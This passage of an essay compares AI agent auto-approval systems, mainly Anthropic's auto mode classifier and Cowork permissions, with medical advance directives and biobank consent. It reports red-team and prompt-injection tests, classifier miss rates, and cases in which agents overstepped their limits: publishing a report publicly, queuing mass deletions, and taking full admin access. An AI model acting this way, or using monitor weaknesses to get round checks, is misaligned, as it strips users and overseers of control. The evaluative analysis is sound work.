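Unlike UK Biobank, reviewed auto-approval checks actions as they occur, so permission at the start doesn't settle everything that follows. Yet some actions never reach the reviewer, including most edits inside the project folder in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic justifies this exception by saying that users can look over the edits afterwards through version control, which is reasonable for a programmer. Maya should find out whether her shop's folder is under version control, and whether saving a file there changes the live website. If saving does change the live site, an unchecked edit to the checkout page would reach her customers before she could review it.

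A problem similar to the borrowed logins can arise when one agent passes part of a job to another. The second agent receives the first one's instructions in the place where a user's would be, so everything the first agent asks for looks authorized by the user. Auto mode therefore checks the instructions before the handover, while it can still tell them apart from the user's own. It reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back, but then it only adds a warning. UK Biobank's platform, by contrast, treated whoever used a registered account as the registered researcher.

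Anthropic publishes the classifier's criteria. By default, only what the user asked for is authorized, and anything the agent chose for itself needs the user's approval. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorize the agent to delete a batch of them. Users can change which places count as trusted, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to make. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

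Maya can rewrite her own checker's rules, which in principle gives her more say than any biobank donor has. But to do it she would have to edit settings written for people who know what a cloud bucket is. A company could let her set the rules by answering questions, or could turn her table of "allow", "ask" and "never" into rules for the classifier.

On Monday, Maya needs a list of what the agent did, which actions the classifier examined, and which it refused and why. The list should come from the software that ran the actions, because if her only source is the agent's own summary, she is relying on the agent whose work was supposed to be checked. The list should also mark the actions that nothing reviewed, since those are the ones she should spend time on.

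### The program compared with a person

Anthropic has published more evidence than anyone else on how well these checks work. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers refused 13.6% of the planted commands, while the classifier blocked 89%. They knew they were being evaluated, but not why.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that it allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

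| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People refused only 5% of the commands the classifier let through, where their help was most needed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The 5% figure rests on just six refusals.

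A tester who guessed that nothing in the test environment could do real damage had little reason to refuse. Refusals may have declined over a session because testers grew tired, but part of the decline could have come from hasty testers reaching fifty prompts sooner than careful ones. Even early in a session, when testers were fresh, they approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

The study didn't measure careful reviewers. Anthropic has said elsewhere that for people who examine every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". So the experiment supports only the conclusion that the classifier does better than habitually clicking yes, which seems to be common among real users.

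Anthropic's evidence from real work is harder to interpret. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is something like deleting rows from a live database. It separately scored how explicitly the user had asked for the harm. By these scores, the rate of serious unrequested harm was 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode.

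Besides the fact that users chose their own mode, the comparison depends on how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, where agents work longer without interruption. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The scoring is also uncertain because a model had to judge what the user had asked for, which is the classifier's known weakness. If the scoring model was lenient in the same way, it would have counted some actions the classifier wrongly allowed as requested by the user.

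Two outside companies also tested the product. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks planting attacks in records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

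Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against hostile instructions hidden in the material they read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attempts succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models with every check turned off, so the result is almost no evidence that the classifier helps. Attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which is the test's clearest evidence that a reviewer helps. OpenAI has since changed its reviewer, which could alter the Auto-review figure.

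### When the seller supplies the checker

The same company sells Maya the agent, builds the program that checks it, and publishes most of the evidence that the program works. Ethics committees often have a similar conflict of interest. The committee that approved the schizophrenia research on Havasupai blood belonged to the university that employed the researchers, and UK Biobank makes its own access decisions. But insiders have the advantage of knowing the work. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' past misbehavior and designed the classifier around it, which an outsider could not easily have done.

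Outside pressure makes an inside committee tolerable. UK Biobank can be refused approval by an outside ethics committee and investigated by a public authority, and it had to explain itself to half a million participants. Anthropic answers to its customers and invited outside testers, but Apollo, one of those testers, could only make recommendations, and Anthropic decided what to do about them.

The conflict matters most in deciding how strict the check should be. Auto mode's classifier first runs a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower one that rechecks the blocked actions and can release them. In Anthropic's own tests, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. If those rates held for the 2,000 actions of Maya's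 weekend, the fast filter alone would interrupt the agent about 170 times without good reason, and both stages together would do so about eight times.

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the lenient version. People turn off a checker that interrupts constantly, and then nothing is checked. But the company earns money when agents run for longer, and the loss from a missed deletion falls on the user first. A programmer with good backups might sensibly accept a 17% miss rate to avoid 160 interruptions. Someone who is asleep, and whose livelihood is one website, might prefer the agent to be stopped too often. An ethics committee that included members of the public would at least hear from both kinds of people. Anthropic chose for them, although it published the numbers. It could offer the strict version as a setting at little cost.

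Until she has that choice, Maya can rely on the seller's checker for actions she can undo, and on her card limit and restricted hosting login for those she can't. The bank and the web host gain nothing by letting the agent go further, and they can enforce these limits without understanding what she meant.

Maya's attention is best spent before the agent starts. Claude Code users reject their agents' plans far more often than individual requests. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but people who reject a plan have usually read it. On Thursday evening, Maya could ask for one page on how the agent plans to keep the shop running until Monday. One line would read "Free up space by removing old backups," which she would understand and could cross out.

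## Handling what the authorization did not foresee

Crossing out one line of the plan protects Maya's backups, but a plan lists only what the agent expects to do. Suppose that on Saturday night, while she is asleep, the agent finds several hundred customer records that look like duplicates and are slowing down the shop. It could delete them in a second, but neither the plan nor her table of rules mentions duplicate records.

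Unforeseen circumstances are the central difficulty with advance directives. People write directives about illnesses they have never had, often years ahead, and someone else then has to apply them to a situation the writer may never have imagined.

### When a refusal stops applying

In England and Wales, adults can refuse a medical treatment in advance under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The person must have capacity when she decides and must specify the treatment, though she can use everyday words. Her refusal takes effect if a doctor later proposes that treatment and she can no longer decide. If the treatment would keep her alive, she must also have put the refusal in writing, signed it before a witness, and stated that it applies even if her life is at risk.

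Sections 24 to 26 of the Act separate whether a refusal is still valid from whether it applies to the case at hand. A refusal stops being valid if the person who made it withdraws it while she has capacity, later gives someone else legal authority over the same treatment, or does anything else clearly inconsistent with it. A valid refusal does not apply if the doctor proposes a different treatment or the circumstances she specified are absent. It also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds for believing that circumstances exist which she did not anticipate, and which would have affected her decision if she had.

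A surprise is therefore not enough by itself to set aside an advance refusal. A woman with lung disease might refuse a ventilator because she doesn't want to spend her last months attached to one. If a wasp sting then causes a severe allergic reaction and she needs a ventilator for two days, her doctor has good grounds for thinking that the refusal doesn't apply, because she probably never considered this situation and her reason for refusing has nothing to do with it. If instead her lungs fail as she expected, but the hospital has a quieter ventilator than any she knew about, that is also a surprise, but it would hardly have changed her mind.

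A valid and applicable refusal has the same force as if the patient had refused on the spot. *Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) describes the case of Brenda Grant, whom a hospital fed by tube for 22 months against her directive. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000 to settle. But a doctor isn't liable for treating a patient unless satisfied that a valid and applicable refusal exists, and isn't liable for withholding treatment if she reasonably believes that one does. In a doubtful case, the doctor or the hospital can apply to the Court of Protection. Until the court decides, the doctor may keep the patient alive and do whatever she reasonably believes necessary to prevent a serious deterioration.

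These rules favor treatment in cases of doubt, which makes sense because nobody can reverse a death. But they also let a doctor who would rather not follow a directive cite doubt as the reason. *Translation of patients' advance directives in intensive care units* describes a study of 477 patients who died in intensive care at a German university hospital in 2010 and 2011. Only 13% had directives, and doctors followed only half of these, because they judged that the patient's condition didn't match the one described. When researchers reviewed the medical records, they found a match for 89%. The researchers had the advantage of knowing that every patient had died, and the directives' wording often left room for interpretation. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that doctors can easily conclude that a directive doesn't apply.

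Ruck Keene argues that doctors' doubts are genuine only if the doctors have taken steps to investigate them. He also calls advance decisions "very powerful, but very brittle", and advises people to add a statement of their values. If the advance decision fails, whoever decides instead can then see what the patient cared about. Maya's stated purpose similarly shows what she cares about if her table fails.

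### Why refusals bind and requests do not

Oliver Burke was 45 and had a degenerative brain disease that would eventually leave him unable to swallow. He feared that doctors would stop feeding him by tube because they thought his life was no longer worth living. A High Court judge declared that Burke's decision to be fed, made either at the time or in a valid advance directive, would settle the question, at least until he was comatose and close to death. The Court of Appeal set that declaration aside in *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005).

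The appeal judges held that a competent patient may refuse any treatment, even one that would save his life, but can't insist on a treatment that his doctor thinks would not benefit him. The doctor works out which treatments are suitable, and the patient accepts one or refuses them all. If he wants something else, the doctor should offer to arrange a second opinion but needn't provide the treatment. The judges found the same distinction in the Mental Capacity Act. Doctors must comply with a valid advance refusal. They must consider an advance request when deciding what is in the patient's best interests, but they don't have to follow it.

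Burke was still protected, because doctors already have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep their patients alive, which normally includes tube feeding. His wish to be fed reinforced that duty but did not create it. The judges said that a doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by withdrawing tube feeding against his wishes would have no defence to a charge of murder.

Unforeseen events usually undermine an advance request for treatment more than an advance refusal. A refusal preserves the patient's existing right not to be touched without permission, and others can respect it in any circumstances by not acting. Honoring a request requires someone to act, perhaps years later and knowing things the patient didn't, when the treatment may have become useless or harmful.

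Maya's "never" column lists refusals, but her "allow" column is weaker because it permits actions without requiring them. Suppose a rush of visitors on Saturday turns out to be automated programs copying her photographs of lamps. She has allowed up to $60 for extra server capacity, but she had customers in mind, and she would be paying to serve programs that will never buy anything. The English test for surprises works well when applied to this permission. There are reasonable grounds to believe that she didn't anticipate the copying and that it would have affected her decision, so the agent shouldn't rely on her permission.

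### When the patient has changed

The unforeseen circumstance can be a change in the person who gave the authorization. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* use a former Jehovah's Witness as an example. Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, so by leaving the faith she may have undermined her advance refusal without withdrawing it.

This is much harder if the change comes after she has lost capacity. Ruck Keene points out that if only what she did before then counted, a directive could oblige doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. In the 2021 case *Re PW*, the judge held that what a patient says or does after losing capacity can also count, but only if it is clearly inconsistent with the refusal remaining her fixed decision. The judge added that courts shouldn't strain to find an inconsistency. In an earlier case, another judge remarked that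 a patient's fleeting statements that she would accept treatment would not have been enough.

A lawyer could also argue that the patient's new wishes are circumstances she didn't anticipate. Ruck Keene warns that this comes "perilously close to replacing [the patient's] autonomy with paternalism". That argument would defeat almost any directive, since people write directives for a time when they will be different.

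In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for following the earlier self's wishes. He discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She painted, listened to music and enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that years before, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He distinguished her experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, from her critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a whole good. He thought that only the competent Margo could judge her critical interests, and that respecting her autonomy meant letting her shape her whole life, including its end. If she caught pneumonia, he concluded, her doctors should let her die even though she seemed to be enjoying herself.

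Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, replied in 1995 that the Margo who exists now has interests that deserve protection. Many people don't think of their lives as a story that has to end in the right way. People sign directives knowing little about what dementia is like, and they can't later revise them as other patients do when an illness proves more bearable than they feared. Dresser also asked whether someone whose memory and personality have changed so much is still the person who signed.

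In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska rejected an assumption behind Dworkin's argument. Many people with Alzheimer's can still value things after they can no longer plan their lives or weigh up a treatment. To value something is to think that it's worth wanting and that it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, which is more than craving it. This doesn't require a view of one's whole life. A woman who can't manage her medicines may still care about being useful to others, and Jaworska thinks her carers should help her act on that.

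Jaworska's view seems the most convincing for patients who can still value things, because it explains why their present wishes have authority without treating every passing reluctance as a change of mind. It doesn't settle how to treat someone like Margo if she is content but can no longer value anything.

*Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* reports a German survey about such a case, in which a patient had refused life-prolonging treatment, including antibiotics, once she could no longer reliably recognize her family. A quarter of respondents would not follow her refusal when she developed pneumonia. When the directive added that it should hold even if she appeared content, 16.3% still would not. Evidence that she had foreseen her own contentment therefore persuaded about a third of those who had been unwilling. The rest seem to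 have agreed with Dresser that such foresight doesn't settle whether to follow the directive.

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old nursing home patient with advanced Alzheimer's. The latest version of her written request asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right, but by 2016 she could no longer judge that. She sometimes said she wanted to die and at other times that it was too soon. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and relatives held her when she moved during the injection.

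A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor of murder in 2019, and in April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court agreed. It ruled that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer confirm it, as long as the other legal conditions are met, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. If the wording is unclear, the doctor may interpret it based on what the patient intended. But a patient's words or behavior can rule out euthanasia if they show that her condition is not the one she foresaw. Dutch doctors may always decline such a request.

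The ruling is a poor model for an agent, though it may be the best the law can do for patients who can no longer answer. The doctor resolved an ambiguity in favor of an irreversible act. Maya, unlike the patient, will be the same competent person on Saturday as she was on Thursday, so the agent should follow her latest instruction unless she has asked it to hold her to an earlier rule, which raises separate questions.

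### How well others guess

If a directive doesn't settle a question, the *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* on dialysis leaves the decision to a representative appointed by the patient, who must follow the patient's presumed will. Patients disagree about how much freedom such a representative should have.

In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 competent dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's. They also asked how much leeway a doctor and surrogate should have to override that choice if they thought this would be better for the patient. Of the patients, 39% would give no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot, and 31% complete leeway. Patients who gave the same instruction to stop dialysis could therefore differ on how strictly it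 should be followed, and a reader could not tell what a patient wanted unless the directive also said how much leeway to allow.

Surrogates often guess wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies in which surrogates predicted how patients would answer questions about imaginary medical situations. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

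Research on dementia is a little more encouraging about discussion. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71%, with a range from 33% to 100%, and includes a study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences did markedly better. But *I Wish I Knew* reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the discussions made surrogates more confident but not more accurate. An agent that has read all Maya's email might be similarly overconfident, because it would have plenty of material for a plausible answer.

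Patients' own predictions are not much better. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills, which are written instructions about treatment near death, have failed as public policy. For them to work, people would have to write them, know what they will want, and state it clearly. The document would then have to reach the people making the decision, who would have to understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider think these conditions are mostly impossible to meet. Only about 18% of Americans had a living will at the time, and in a group of dialysis patients who all thought living wills were a good idea, 35% had one.

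The condition most relevant to auto-approval is knowing what one will want. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an analysis of 11 studies, which found that patients' preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same 71% of the time over periods as short as two years. This figure and the surrogates' 68% measure different things, but together they suggest that a surrogate's guess predicts what a patient wants now about as well as the patient's own statement from two years ago.

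Wording also changed people's answers. In one experiment, 201 elderly people considered the same medical situation with the treatment described in different ways. The share who chose the treatment was 12% when the description was negative, 18% when it followed the wording of an existing directive, and 30% when it was positive. More than three-quarters changed their minds at least once.

Fagerlin and Schneider don't reject the legal documents by which people appoint a surrogate, and they could imagine recommending a living will to a patient whose crisis is imminent and whose preferences are specific and strong. Maya is closer to that patient than to the average signer of a living will. Her authorization lasts four days and concerns a business she knows well, so her preferences are less likely to change. But she knows much less about servers than about lamps, and different wording of the questions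 could easily have changed her answers.

The same doubts have spread to advance care planning, in which patients sign documents and also discuss their future treatment with doctors and relatives. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) cites a 2018 review of 80 earlier reviews, covering 1,600 articles. It found no evidence that planning influenced decisions at the end of life, made care more likely to match patients' goals, or improved how patients and families rated that care.

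Defenders of planning disputed that it had failed. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues had already answered an earlier editorial by Morrison, saying they were at least as disappointed as he was by the state of the research but thought his conclusions faulty. In a reply summarized in UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*, Rebecca Sudore and other researchers who run trials of planning described areas of agreement, including that planning should prepare patients and the people close to them for communication and medical decisions. The podcast GeriPal invited people from both sides and also found that they agreed on a surprising amount.

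If the aim is to prepare people for decisions, predicting each one correctly matters less. Maya should therefore spend less effort trying to foresee every surprise and more arranging how the agent will reach her.

A language model might predict which treatment a patient would choose better than relatives do. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a proposal to train one on material by or about the patient. Other researchers, two of whom had earlier criticized the proposal, have built a similar prototype using somewhat different methods. It was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as human surrogates.

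Nobody can check such a prediction in the case where it matters. The patient can't answer and may die, and if he recovers, the illness may have changed his mind. Earp and colleagues reply that the same is true of relatives' predictions and of any other method. The best available test is to compare predictions with the answers of people who can still speak for themselves.

This is a good reason to predict the wishes of unconscious patients, but also a good reason not to predict Maya's when she can be asked. If her agent guessed as accurately as the prototype and met ten unforeseen questions over the weekend, it would get about three wrong. The medical figures may not carry over to questions about a website, but the agent wouldn't need to guess if it phoned her.

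### The surgeon who finds something else

Maya is more like a patient under anaesthetic than one with dementia, because the patient under anaesthetic will be able to answer in a few hours. Courts have had to decide when a surgeon who finds something unexpected may deal with it immediately.

In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided by the Minnesota Supreme Court in 1905, a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon examined her left ear and found it in worse condition. Her family doctor, who was in the room, agreed, and the surgeon operated on the left ear instead. He operated skilfully, but the court held that it was an assault. The judges accepted that a surgeon may go beyond what the patient agreed to if he discovers an unexpected condition that endangers her life or health. The left ear was not an emergency, and he could have waited for her to wake up.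 The family doctor's agreement was evidence that the operation was medically sensible, but he had no authority to permit it.

The North Carolina Supreme Court gave surgeons more freedom in *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956). While removing a woman's appendix, a surgeon found cysts on an ovary and punctured them. She developed a painful inflammation of the veins in her leg and sued him. The court observed that in major internal surgery, both patient and surgeon know the diagnosis can't be certain until the surgeon looks inside. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the patient's consent therefore lets the surgeon correct a diseased condition in the area of the original incision if sound medical judgment requires it. This rule applies when the patient can't consent and nobody with authority to consent for her is immediately available.

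The decisions can be reconciled. Leaving the cysts might have meant cutting the patient open again, with the risks of another operation, while leaving the ear would only have delayed treatment. Dolly Rogers's surgeon, whose catch-all form the Louisiana court dismissed, could not have relied on *Kennedy*, because he operated only as a precaution and could have asked her husband.

An agent's situation is usually closer to *Mohr*, because stopping partway through a task seldom does as much harm as a second operation would. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a shop to a new server, for example, may leave the shop offline, so it should raise any doubts before it starts.

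### A rule for surprises

Doctors in England may set aside a patient's advance refusal when circumstances arise that she didn't foresee, partly because she can't tell them whether she still means it and may die if they wait. Neither reason normally applies to Maya. Suppose the agent discovers on Saturday night that the checkout page has charged forty customers twice. Maya has ruled out all messages to customers, but she was picturing a clumsy apology for a delay, and she might well want to write to these people at once. The agent can draft the message, ring her and let her decide. So when something unforeseen happens, an agent's permissions should lapse, but its prohibitions should stay in force until the user lifts them.

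Anthropic has described three actions that auto mode stopped on the company's own systems, and each shows an agent going beyond its instructions:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused and asked the user what to do.
- During a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of specialized chips.
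- After a request to set up read-only access to billing information, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

The failed upload is the clearest case of an unforeseen event. The user had agreed to share the report in a place where only colleagues could see it. The upload's failure did not authorize publishing the report instead, even though that would technically have shared it, much as the bad left ear gave the surgeon a reason to operate but not the patient's consent. In the billing case, nothing unexpected seems to have happened, but the role was far broader than the task needed.

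Anthropic says that in all three cases the agent then found a safer route or checked with the user. The company chose these examples and all are successes, so they illustrate the kind of mistake to plan for but not how often the check catches it.

Maya could add a paragraph to her authorization:

> If you find something these rules don't cover, or something that would probably change my mind about what I've allowed, leave it alone and ask me. Carry on with other work while you wait. If one method fails, use another only if these rules allow it. Nothing you find cancels a "never" rule. If serious damage is happening and I don't answer within 15 minutes, ring my brother. If he doesn't answer either, take the smallest step that stops the damage and that I can reverse, as long as I haven't ruled it out, and tell me straight away.

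The last sentence borrows from the English rule that lets doctors prevent a serious deterioration while a court decides, but it is narrower because it doesn't let the agent override a refusal. When customers are being charged twice, the agent could close the checkout page until somebody answers. Maya would lose some sales on her busiest weekend, perhaps for good, but that would be better than charging another forty people twice.

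By naming her brother, Maya makes him something like a surrogate, so she should tell him how much leeway he has. She might let him approve anything in her "ask" column but not lift a "never" rule. He would probably guess her wishes wrong fairly often, but he can keep trying to reach her, unlike the relative of an unconscious patient, and she can correct him on Sunday.

The duplicate customer records are less urgent. Deleting them would make the shop faster, but her table doesn't mention it, so the agent has to ask. It might avoid asking by classing the records as temporary files, though she also wanted to be asked about those if they were large. It might also reason that her "never" column lists order records but not customer records. But if the shop's software deletes a customer's orders along with the record, the deletion would break the "never" rule as well.

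A better argument for the agent is that Maya has allowed it to make new backups, so it could copy the records first and restore them if she objected. This would help, but it wouldn't undo everything. If the agent kept the wrong record and the shop sent a lamp to the wrong address on Sunday as a result, restoring the backup would not undo the delivery. Leaving the records in place would only slow the system somewhat, and the agent can make up for that by renting extra server capacity within Maya's $60.

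The agent should also look more closely before it asks. Anthropic recently began showing its classifier whether a project contains unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. Maya's agent could similarly check which of the apparent duplicates have different names, addresses or orders. It should then tell her how many records there are, how many differ, whether she can undo a deletion, and that it will leave them all alone if she doesn't reply. Nothing is breaking, so the message can wait until morning. When Maya opens the list on Sunday, she finds near the top two records that aren't duplicates, for a mother and daughter who share an email address and have each ordered a lamp.

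## Withdrawal, expiry and renewal

Maya can answer the agent's message about the duplicate records. She can also withdraw the whole authorization on Sunday if she has had enough, just as participants in medical research can withdraw their consent. Someone who consents once to many later actions has a long time to change her mind or forget that she agreed.

### The right to leave

The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, lets a person end an experiment if his physical or mental state makes it seem impossible to go on. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's rules for research on people, sets no such condition, so participants may withdraw at any time "without reprisal". The Association's Declaration of Taipei extends the right to biobank donors, who may alter their consent or ask the biobank to withdraw their identifiable data and their samples,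 but this right "applies to future use".

Withdrawal from a biobank has large limits. Finished studies keep the donor's data, and once the biobank has irreversibly removed the link between a sample and her name, she can't withdraw the sample because nobody can tell which one is hers.

*Ethical aspects of human biobanks* (Budimir, Polašek and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 154 publications. Most writers accepted broad consent on certain conditions, including that donors could withdraw at any time. The literature had not settled what a donor can withdraw, or at what point in a study. A donor might want to stop receiving letters, stop further additions from her medical records, be left out of new studies, or have her blood destroyed. If the biobank offers only one way to withdraw, it has to guess which of these she wants.

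Maya also has several things to take back. If she switches off auto-approval, the agent has to ask before each step, but it still has her hosting login and card number. If she cancels the login and the card, the agent can no longer act on her shop, but the company may still hold what the agent read there. Anthropic, for example, keeps a memory of what came up in a user's chats and tasks, and according to its *Release notes* (2026), users can edit or delete each item.

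### A right that people forget

Mark Rothstein, Prabha Rajasekaran and Edward Dove argue in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* (July 2025) that the right to withdraw protects people poorly by itself. They describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a biobank a blood sample and permanent access to her health records. She sees little risk because the records contain nothing embarrassing. Years later they mention a mental illness, domestic violence or a sexually transmitted infection. She might refuse if asked now, but researchers don't usually ask, and she is unlikely to remember what she signed.

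Rothstein and his co-authors call withdrawal an opt-out right that the individual has to initiate, and they think donors are likely to forget about it. They don't measure this, but it is hard to doubt over decades. The same problem led Mikkelsen and colleagues to propose regular letters to donors. Forgetting also makes a low number of withdrawals poor evidence that donors are content.

In the United States, the Common Rule accepts broad consent with no end date. HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which protects medical records, normally requires an authorization to have an expiry date or event, but a research form can give the date as "none". UK Biobank's consent form covers access to participants' records "even after my incapacity or death". Rothstein and his co-authors know of no European country that explicitly limits how long such access may last.

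One proposal is that the Privacy Rule should cut off researchers' access to a person's future identifiable records after a fixed period, such as five years. A biobank could then contact donors electronically and ask them to renew their authorization. Researchers will object that they can't reach some donors and that others will say no. When donors can't be reached, though, the biobank keeps the sample and the records it already has, and loses only the new ones. Donors who say no are using a right that every research participant already has, and inconvenience to researchers is not enough to override it.

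At present, the biobank keeps receiving a donor's records if the donor says nothing. Under the proposed five-year limit, it would stop receiving them if the donor said nothing, but it would keep what it already holds.

The European Health Data Space, a new EU regulation on the use of electronic health data, limits how long researchers can use the data. A public body in each country will issue permits that last only as long as the stated purpose requires, up to ten years, and the holder can ask for another ten. These limits apply to the permit rather than to anyone's consent, and they don't cover records outside the regulation. Still, combining them is a good approach, because the purpose limit ends most permits early and the ten-year maximum stops projects that would otherwise never finish.

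### Asking again

Under dynamic consent, a biobank tries to keep a donor's permission current by staying in touch with her. She gets an online account where she can read about the research and choose which kinds to allow. A short quiz often tests whether she has understood. When researchers propose something new, the system checks her choices or asks her. She can change her choices at any time, and the changes apply to later studies.

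*On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual criticism that donors must constantly manage their consent and may face too many choices and tire of them. Budimir and colleagues found earlier writers who thought repeated contact could confuse, worry or even harass people. Michael and Roesner cite similar findings about computer prompts.

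A serious objection to asking often is that people may start to say yes out of habit. In one respect, this is worse than no renewal at all, because it creates a new record of consent that the person never really considered.

Alexiou and colleagues also ask what should happen to a donor who never responds. They ask this about a newer proposal, in which a language model explains the uses of each sample, but the question arises in any system of renewal. If the donor stays in on the old terms, renewal does nothing for the people most likely to have forgotten. If she drops out, the biobank ends up with the bias that asking only once was meant to avoid.

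An agent's user loses much less if her consent lapses, since she can switch the setting back on in a few seconds. An auto-approval can therefore expire without a renewal request. Asking her to renew ten standing permissions every month would mean 120 requests a year. If each permission instead ends with its task, she gets none, and she grants it again only when she has a use for it and so a reason to think about it.

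### What agents let users take back

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed for agents. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allowed it only between sessions, so users couldn't do it while an agent was in the middle of a long job. Two other systems learned rules from users' decisions to allow or refuse an action, but gave users no way to prevent or undo this learning. A single approval could therefore become a rule that the user never wrote and couldn't remove. Some designers may have left revocation out of their descriptions because they were testing other ideas. Even so, six of 21 is a low count for a feature that is considered basic in research ethics.

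Of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026, all but Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, did better at letting users change permissions over time. After giving Cowork access to a folder, they found no way to revoke that access in the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the app's history and regained access when reopened, although the app's warning had suggested otherwise. As far as they could tell, the only permanent remedies were the operating system's controls, where these existed, or uninstalling the app.

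Anthropic has since fixed part of this. On June 23, Anthropic (2026) let users delete Cowork sessions, and they can't reopen a deleted session. New tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on the company's servers since October 6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each of these sessions gets a temporary environment, which the system destroys when the session ends. Tasks people started on their own computers before October 6 continue there.

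Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes no control for revoking an existing task's access to a folder, and the company's release notes had announced none as of November 12. The user can end the access by deleting the session, but this also deletes the conversation showing what the agent did, which she has good reason to keep if she suspects that something went wrong.

The move to Anthropic's servers also removed a crude way of stopping the agent. When a session ran on the user's own computer, closing the app or letting the computer sleep could end the work. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that a session on its servers keeps running when the desktop app is closed, though it can no longer reach files on the computer. It can still use online accounts the user has connected, such as her email. Many people probably still assume that closing their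 laptop stops the agent.

Some permissions outlast their task by design. Folders attached to a Cowork project are available in every new session the user starts there until she changes the project. Scheduled tasks run even when all her devices are off. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* advises users to review past runs and to pause or delete tasks they no longer need, and it says they are responsible for what scheduled tasks do. This advice is sound, but it relies on the user's memory, as the biobank relies on the donor's.

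A permission can also widen by accident. Users can set a tool, such as one that sends email, to "Always ask". If they later choose "Always allow", even in a hurry on a phone, that choice overrides the earlier one.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works in a web browser, describes controls much closer to what users need. The agent's settings page lists the sites where the user has allowed all actions, lets her revoke each permission and shows a history of permissions. But the permissions have no end date, so the list helps only people who open it.

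| Permission | How long it lasts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent under the Common Rule | As long as the form says, which can be indefinitely | It continues |
| The proposed limit on health records | Five years, for example | New records stop; the biobank keeps the old ones |
| European Health Data Space permit | As long as the purpose needs, up to ten years, with a possible extension of ten | The researcher's access ends |
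| "Always allow" for a website in Claude in Chrome | Until the user revokes it | It continues |
| Scheduled task in Cowork | Until the user pauses or deletes it | It continues |

### Terms for ending an auto-approval

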